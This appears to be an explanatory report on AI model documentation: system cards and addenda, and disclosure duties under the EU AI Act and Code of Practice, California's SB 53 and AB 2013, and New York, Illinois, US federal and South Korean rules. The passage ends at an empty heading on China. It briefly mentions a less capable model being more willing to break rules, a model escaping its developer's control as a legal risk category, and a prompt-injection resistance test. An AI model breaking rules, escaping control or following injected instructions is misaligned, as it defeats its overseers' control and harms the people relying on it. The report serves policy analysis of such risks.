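Google's later releases have documents, but it isn't always easy to tell whether they were published on time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives a full date, August 1, but labels it "published/updated", so it could be the date of first publication or of a later update. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives only a month. A card should state the day it was first published and the day the model was released, so that readers don't have to reconstruct them from news articles.

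Sometimes the card comes out before most people can use the model. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 card when it opened a preview that was limited to a small group of partners at the US government's request. In other cases a model has a card but a stronger variant doesn't. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. A buyer should check that the exact model name on the price list appears in the card.

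### Addenda and short updates

Developers now release new versions so often that many get an addendum to an earlier card instead of a new card. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, four of the eight latest entries in late November 2026 were addenda or updates. One of them, an addendum to the Astra card, covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI also covers dots, its always-on personal agents, in an appendix to the Astra card, so readers looking for the safety document on dots need to know that Astra powers them.

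Companies usually justify a short update by saying that the new model is similar to one they have already assessed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes the safeguards as "largely the same" as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. To learn what the safeguards are, a reader has to open the older cards and guess what has changed.

Anthropic uses a similar argument to reduce testing. For a model that isn't at the frontier, it may skip the most laborious studies, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This is reasonable if the older model's safeguards were adequate and the new one has the same safeguards. But a model that is worse on average can still be better at one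 dangerous task, so the developer should check each severe risk separately before relying on the comparison. It should also test the new model's behaviour, because a less capable model may be more willing to break rules.

Small improvements can also add up. Suppose a company compares each model only with the previous one and considers a 5% improvement modest. After ten such improvements, the latest model is 63% better than the first. Anthropic reported "modest capability gains" for Mythos 5.1, and Mowshowitz also called the results for Mythos 5.2 a modest improvement. Fixed thresholds protect against this, provided the company can tell when a model has crossed one.

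A good update includes new tests wherever the change could matter. OpenAI did this in August 2026 for updated GPT-5.6 models, and added dedicated tests for users under 18 for the first time. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most users get them, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

Companies also revise cards after publication. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists changes on September 9, 22 and 29. The company corrected health benchmark scores that had come from a misconfigured test and added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting. Anthropic corrected several charts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication because they had the wrong model's name on them. A buyer or auditor should therefore save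 a dated copy of any card. An addendum that refers to the Astra card should specify the version, since there were four by the end of September.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have four main reasons to withhold information: it could help someone cause harm, it could help a competitor, it is expensive to produce, or there isn't time to write it up before the release.

The danger of misuse is the strongest reason to withhold details from a safety report, but it justifies withholding less than one might expect. In the biology section for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic publishes its thresholds, its rating scales, the experts' individual ratings and the model's weaknesses, without describing the attack scenarios. A reader can follow most of the argument without learning how to carry out an attack. A report could just as safely state which results would have changed the decision.

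Companies often withhold details of how they build their models for commercial reasons. *Behold Mythos!*, on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, lists Mythos 5's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Most readers can judge the biology decision without knowing the model's size. Training data matters more, because a model may score well on a test if it has already seen the answers. Anthropic addresses this in the Dyno tests by using unpublished sequences, so readers have a reason to trust the scores without a list of its datasets.

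The hardest case is information that is both sensitive and essential to the argument. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company decided that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached it, partly because internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It redacted many of those measures from the public risk report. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found nothing in its own tests of Mythos 5.1 to contradict the decision. In November, however, Mowshowitz disputed the same judgement for Mythos 5.2, citing a METR estimate that AI was already accelerating research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is so close to the threshold that the details of the measurement could decide the question, and the public can't see them. For hazardous test details, McCaslin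 and colleagues recommend that an outside body publish its opinion, and the same approach would suit this evidence.

Cost and time limit what a safety report can cover. Expert studies take weeks of work from people who are in short supply, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after that. But the company chooses the release date. A shortage of time can justify a shorter document for a minor update, but it is a poor excuse for omitting the evidence behind a major safety decision, since the people who made the decision must have had that evidence.

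A sensible minimum is that readers can follow a claim from the test to the residual risk, which is the standard behind Samadi's audit framework. Without those connections, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, even a candid and detailed card can leave the public with "a summary of institutional judgement". A company can meet this standard and still keep a good deal secret, because it has to disclose the steps of its argument, not everything it knows. Adding pages doesn't necessarily help meet the standard.

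### Why results are hard to compare

The 22 cards that Campsie and colleagues collected, and the related release pages and reports, contain about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards average about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours each. Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful findings about each model into a summary the size of a Pokémon card. This makes the findings easier to read, but it doesn't make results from different tests comparable.

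Companies often choose different tests, and even when they use the same one, they may give the model different tools, more time to reason or only some of the tasks. One company's results can also shift when it updates a test. When Anthropic recently changed the software for its virology questions with images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right. A buyer should be at least as sceptical of a gap of three or four points between models from different companies.

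Many tests have also become too easy. Campsie and colleagues point out that when scores cluster near the maximum, a higher score is weaker evidence of greater ability. In safety tests, however, small differences near the top can still matter a lot. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in one of OpenAI's tests, up from 96.23%, which means the share of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In such cases, a company should report the failure rate as well as the score. If it switches to a harder test, it also needs to run older models on that test to keep the results comparable.

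Risk thresholds aren't equivalent across companies. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as "High" for biological and chemical risk, and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1. Each company wrote its own definition and chose its own evidence, so readers can't tell from the labels which model is more dangerous.

The safest comparisons are usually between models that one team tested under the same conditions. A table inside a single card doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic generally takes figures for competitors' models from their published results or public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A buyer choosing between two models can use the cards to find out which failures to look for, then run both models on the same sample of its own work.

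## What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these documents compulsory. Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, even one based elsewhere. The documents a company must write depend on what it makes. A general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, can do many tasks, and other companies build products on it. A high-risk system has a purpose that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as selecting job applicants. If a hiring tool runs on another company's language model, the two companies must write different documents.

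Article 50 of the Act also sets "transparency obligations", which are easy to confuse with these documents. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company can do both without publishing anything about how well its product works.

### What model developers must write

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to produce three documents and a policy on complying with copyright law.

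The technical documentation is for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and for national regulators, who receive it only on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, including the model's purpose, architecture, training methods, data, computing power and energy use.

Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set of information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to cover the permitted uses, the size limits on inputs and outputs, what is needed to integrate the model, and the type and origin of the training data.

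The public gets only a summary of the content used for training. Developers must use the AI Office's template for this summary, whether or not they have signed any voluntary code.

These rules don't guarantee that a builder will learn how often the model makes mistakes. Article 53 requires the information to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the minimum list in Annex XII doesn't include test results or known failures. Annex XI requires detailed evaluation results only for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm on a large scale. A developer could therefore provide every listed item and still fall short of the general duty. A builder who notices this gap has good legal grounds to ask for more information.

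Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the first two documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still write the public summary and the copyright policy.

### The Model Documentation Form, field by field

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the AI Office published it on July 10, 2025. Its full text is in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website. Companies that sign the Code can use its *Model Documentation Form* to record what the authorities and builders may need. The form has eight parts, which AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists, and each field has boxes showing who may see the answer:

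| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General information** | | | |
| Developer, model name and versions, release dates, any earlier model it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that a copy is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Model properties** | | | |
| Architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design choices and assumptions | Yes | Yes | No |
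| Maximum sizes | Inputs only | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| **Distribution and licences** | | | |
| Channels through which the model reaches the EU market | Yes | Yes | No |
| Channels open to builders | No | No | Yes |
| Licence | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of licence |
| Other released material, such as training code | Yes | No | Yes |
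| **Use** | | | |
| Acceptable use policy; intended or prohibited uses; suitable types of product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration; required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| **Training process** | | | |
| Stages and methods; reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Data** | | | |
| Types of data; sources, as tick boxes; cleaning and processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data; languages, regions and subjects | Yes | Yes | No |
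| Checks for illegal or unsuitable material; checks for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| **Computing power** | | | |
| Training time | Days | Range | No |
| Operations used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Method of measuring operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Energy** | | | |
| Energy used in training; computation needed to run the model; methods of measuring both | Yes | Yes | No |

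The form is short, with recommended lengths that add up to about 3,000 words, of which roughly 1,100 are for builders. It has no field for test results. Builders also can't see the answer about bias, so a company making a hiring tool can learn that the training data came from web crawling but not what the developer did about bias in it.

Builders should get their part of the documentation without asking. National authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Recipients have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of the answers, but doesn't require publication.

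A builder can also request information that isn't on the form if it needs this to understand the model or comply with the Act. The developer must answer within a reasonable time, and within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. Because the form covers so little about performance, this is probably the most valuable right the Code gives builders. Its main weakness is that the developer may still protect its trade secrets. Requests from the AI Office have no standard deadline, and each one specifies its own.

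Developers must update the documentation when the facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. The period doesn't restart with each update, so a developer could discard a version written in the ninth year after just a year.

### The Model Report and its public summary

For a model with systemic risk, signatories also write a Safety and Security Model Report, which resembles the safety reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish but has a fixed list of contents. Signatories must describe the model, its versions and its intended behaviour, and include the system prompt. They must also explain their safeguards and the limitations of those safeguards, supply any available reports from outside evaluators, and outline how they expect to develop the model over the next six months.

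In the most important part, the developer has to justify why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead. This comes close to what Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's biology judgement. A developer could still describe the conditions so vaguely that nobody could tell when they had been met, so the AI Office should press for numbers.

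The evidence must include every evaluation result that matters to the risks, the scoring methods, and a comparison of the risks when safeguards are on with the risks when the model's full abilities are drawn out. The developer attaches at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples help a regulator see what the test was like, but five are far too few to confirm a low failure rate.

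A developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Only national security law can justify redactions, so the AI Office should be able to read the measures of faster AI research that Anthropic removed from its public risk report, if the company's Model Report relies on them. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes to the wider risks. The AI Office may therefore not receive the test results until three weeks after the model's release.

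A developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as a new ability, a serious incident or a better test. If the developer's own change is the cause, it must update the report before the release. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

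Very little of this documentation has to be public. Signatories to the Code have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier model. Anthropic's 200-page system cards go well beyond this minimum, and the company might still comply with the Code if it cut them to a few pages.

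### Who signed the Code

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code:

- **Large American technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.
- **Other model developers:** Aleph Alpha, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI and OpenAI.
- **Smaller or more specialised signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

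xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It objected to the rest as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek isn't on the list either.

Kaplan had a point about the Code's level of detail, because the Act doesn't mention five random samples or a 14-day deadline. But a company that declines to sign the Code still has to comply with the Act, and has to show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that the AI Office may in practice expect something comparable to the Code, although holding companies to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature. If so, Meta may end up writing much the same documents as signatories, with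 less certainty that they are sufficient. The AI Office can still fine a signatory, but takes its commitments into account when setting the amount.

### Two documents for a high-risk system

The maker of a high-risk system must give its customers instructions for use, and the rules for these are stricter than anything in Microsoft's cards. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must state the product's intended purpose and the accuracy customers can expect, with the metrics behind it and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Microsoft's definition of performance for Copilot, "The application performs as users expect", would not meet this requirement.

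The maker must describe the circumstances in which normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also explain how people should oversee the system, how to keep it working properly and, where relevant, how to use its logs. "When appropriate", it must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people, which seems appropriate for any tool that ranks applicants.

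Article 13 doesn't set a minimum score, so a mediocre product can still have compliant instructions. With invented figures, an entry for the ranking tool might read:

> We tested version 3.2 on 4,000 past applications for office jobs. The tool placed 81% of the applicants whom recruiters had judged suitable in the top quarter, but only 62% of suitable applicants with a career break of more than two years. Recruiters who read only the top quarter will miss many of these people. The tool should not be used to choose staff for dismissal, because we have not tested it for that purpose.

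Besides the instructions, the maker must complete a technical file before it sells the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file's purpose is to show the authorities, and the outside bodies that certify some systems, that the product complies. Customers have no general right to see it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the design choices, training data, risk management, cybersecurity, accuracy for particular groups, and a plan for monitoring the product after release. The maker must also explain why its performance metrics suit the product.

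The file must contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. This makes it riskier to write them after the decision to ship, because somebody would have to sign a false date.

Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical file. An amending law extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million (Steptoe, 2026).

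### The dates as they now stand

The same law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to difficulties with the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance. The main dates combine the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the transition rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*:

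| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
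| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A high-risk system already on the market when its rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027, sell it to private employers for years and never have to give them an accuracy figure. This gives companies a reason to launch early and describe every update as minor. A private employer buying such a tool in 2027 should make the contract require the information listed in Article 13.

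### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to take the following steps against the developer of a general-purpose model:

- Request information and documents.
- Obtain access to the model and evaluate it.
- Require the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk.
- In serious cases, have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

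The percentage determines the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. An inaccurate answer to a request can itself lead to a fine, so a developer needs to check its replies as carefully as its published documents.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. This approach makes sense for a new regulator, but the public may never learn what the office found in a dialogue or what changed as a result.

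The AI Office also supervises products whose maker developed the underlying model, along with AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In these cases, it can inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose penalties that grow until a company complies. National authorities supervise most other products. Under this rule, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's assistant built on the same model.

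The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for builders who believe a model's developer has broken the rules. A builder can use the third channel if it hasn't received its part of the documentation.

### One hiring product and its documents

Suppose a software firm sells the applicant-ranking tool to a city council. The tool runs on another company's language model, which has systemic risk, and the model's developer has signed the Code. Once the high-risk rules apply, the documents pass along this chain:

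| From | To | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Public | Summary of training content |
| Model developer | AI Office | Model Report, by the release date; other documentation on request |
| Model developer | Software firm | Builders' part of the documentation; answers to further questions within 14 days |
| Model developer and software firm | Each other | Written agreement on information, technical access and help |
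| Software firm | National authority | Technical file, on request |
| Software firm | City council | Instructions for use |
| City council | National authority | Results of a fundamental rights impact assessment |
| City council | Applicants | Notice that it uses the tool |

The written agreement matters most, because the standard documentation omits much of what the software firm needs. The Act requires the agreement to specify the information, access and assistance the firm needs to comply. The firm should ask for the model's bias test results, access to run its own tests, and notice before the developer changes the model.

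The firm also has to test its own tool for bias. This may require data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally restricts. The Act allows the firm to use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

The council needs an impact assessment because it is a public body. An ordinary private employer using the same tool wouldn't need one. Taylor Wessing explains that the council must complete the assessment before it first uses the tool, and must cover how and how often it will use the tool, who will be affected, the risks, the human oversight, and what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The council can't do this well without the software firm's instructions. If the instructions omit the lower figure for applicants with career breaks, the council will probably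 miss the problem in its assessment too.

If the council instead buys a general office assistant and sets it up to rank applicants, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. The council can then become the assistant's legal provider and have to write the technical file itself. The original maker must supply documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it "clearly specified" that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. The wording of a warning in a product document can therefore determine whether the maker has to help. Microsoft tells Cowork customers to avoid uses that could affect someone's life opportunities, but a lawyer could dispute whether "avoid" is clear enough. A maker that wants this protection should write "Do not use this product to select job applicants."

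If a rejected applicant complains, the national authority can demand the technical file from the software firm. The authority has to ask the AI Office for facts about the underlying model, and the Office then asks the developer. The applicant sees none of these papers. Besides the notice, the Act gives them a right to have the council explain the tool's role in the decision.

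## What California, other states and other countries require

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the most detailed documents go to a regulator, and the public sees little of them. California requires less detail but makes developers publish more of it. Its main law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law's start date is January 1, 2026, and Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

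### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 500 billion parameters for every token would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens.

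Computing power used in later training also counts toward the threshold. If a developer spends 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on the original model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a start-up that makes small adjustments to someone else's model isn't covered.

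A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, and most of these concern "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

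- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of the failures that product documents describe. For example, it doesn't cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants or a health chatbot that misleads its users one at a time.

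### What the transparency report contains

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report has seven required items:

1. the developer's website
2. a way for a person to contact the developer
3. the model's release date
4. the languages it supports
5. the types of output it produces, such as text or images
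6. its intended uses
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use

The list would fit on half a page. It doesn't include known limitations or test results, which model cards were invented mainly to report.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. With invented facts, a developer could argue that this is enough:

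> Under our framework, we assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It did not reach any of our thresholds. One outside organisation tested it for cyber risks. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release.

Readers would learn the decision but almost nothing about the evidence for it. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch", which accurately describes this part of it.

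A developer can put all of this in a system card or model card instead of writing a separate report, but should still check the card against the list. Even a 200-page card would be incomplete if it omitted the supported languages. A one-page index at the front showing where each item appears would help the company's lawyers and the regulator.

The deadline is the strictest part of the rule. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that released a frontier model today and published its model card late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would therefore probably break the law, even if it labeled the model "experimental".

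Updates are easier to leave undocumented because large developers write their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. They must publish the criteria, so readers can at least check whether a company followed them.

### Safety frameworks and false statements

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how they set risk thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and manage the risks of using their models internally. They must review the framework at least once a year and comply with it. Breaking a promise in the framework therefore violates state law. The first public allegation of an SB 53 breach, made in February 2026, was that OpenAI had broken such a promise.

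This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will not deploy a model above this score" takes a legal risk that a developer with a "holistic" process avoids. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and publish its justification four weeks later.

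The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to let developers choose their own tests, but a weaker reason to let them leave the results out of the public summary.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban should cover blog posts and interviews too, because it isn't limited to formal documents. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief without a good basis isn't exempt. A writer who claims that a model "cannot" help someone make a weapon should have evidence that it cannot.

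Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But since the report only has to contain summaries, a developer can often leave out an awkward detail without marking a redaction.

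Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These filings are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2027.

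The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

### Training data under AB 2013

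AB 2013, a separate California law, covers far more companies than SB 53. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to post documentation of the training data for any generative AI system available to Californians that they released or substantially modified on or after January 1, 2022. The law has no revenue or computing-power threshold, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open model for a public recipe app must publish this documentation even though it has no obligations under SB 53.

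The law asks for a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers:

- their sources or owners, and how they serve the system's purpose
- the approximate number of data points and what types there are
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- how the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
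- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

AB 2013 exempts some systems, such as those whose only purpose is security or operating aircraft. It has no penalty clause of its own, so California would have to enforce it through more general laws, such as its ban on unfair business practices.

Developers can reuse some of their California documentation for the EU's public summary of training content, but the two aren't interchangeable, because the EU has a template while California lists topics and leaves the level of detail open. A description such as "publicly available web pages, licensed text and synthetic data" names three kinds of source but doesn't help a photographer find out whether a company trained on their pictures.

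### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, an amendment that replaced its text with one much closer to California's SB 53. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the same seven items for the transparency report and the same four summaries for large developers that SB 53 requires, so a company can write one document for both states.

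The remaining differences mostly make New York stricter. Developers there have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer's safety framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which might eventually settle how detailed a summary has to be.

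Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The New York Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, certain owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. A late filing costs $1,000 a day.

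Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its thresholds and maximum fines are the same as New York's. According to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

The main addition is that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act. They must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Readers of a system card will then have a second document to compare it with. But the audits check compliance rather than whether the model is safe, so an auditor could confirm that a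 company followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration opposes these laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and states kept legislating. Illinois passed its act "despite strong opposition" from the administration (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In late November 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

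Congress could override these state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. That concern was reasonable, because a federal law that removes state duties before its own duties take effect could leave the public with fewer documents than it has now.

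The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 leave stronger state laws in place. None of them is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what companies would have to show, and to whom:

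- **FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan).** Developers would open their models to independent verification organisations, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that an earlier version required large developers to provide transparency reports as well as undergo audits.
- **MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff).** Developers would also go through independent verification, and would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. In practice, they would have to submit their evidence in advance.
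- **SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer).** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, including the companies' own staff. The government could also make developers specify limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

All three would give evaluators or officials more to examine than SB 53 does, but customers wouldn't necessarily have more to read, since a government evaluator can see a company's raw test results without the company publishing them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months.

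The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an outside safety auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments set no deadline for completing the audits. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit isn't finished.

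### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law has applied since January 22, 2026. It includes duties for ordinary products as well as the largest models, so its scope is closer to that of the EU's AI Act than to that of SB 53.

Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care. They must also label generated content. Both duties resemble the EU's rules on chatbots and deepfakes.

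Companies that provide high-impact AI must also have plans for managing risks and protecting users, human oversight, and a way to explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data as far as technically feasible. They must publish the main points on their websites, along with the name and contact details of the person who oversees the system, but may leave out trade secrets. They must keep the supporting documents for five years. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, a Korean applicant could look up how the company says it manages the risks, while a European applicant has no right to see the technical file.

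Developers of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and submit the results to South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, but the public doesn't automatically receive them.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry can also order a company to correct or suspend a service, which matters much more to a large company than the fine.

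### China's filing system

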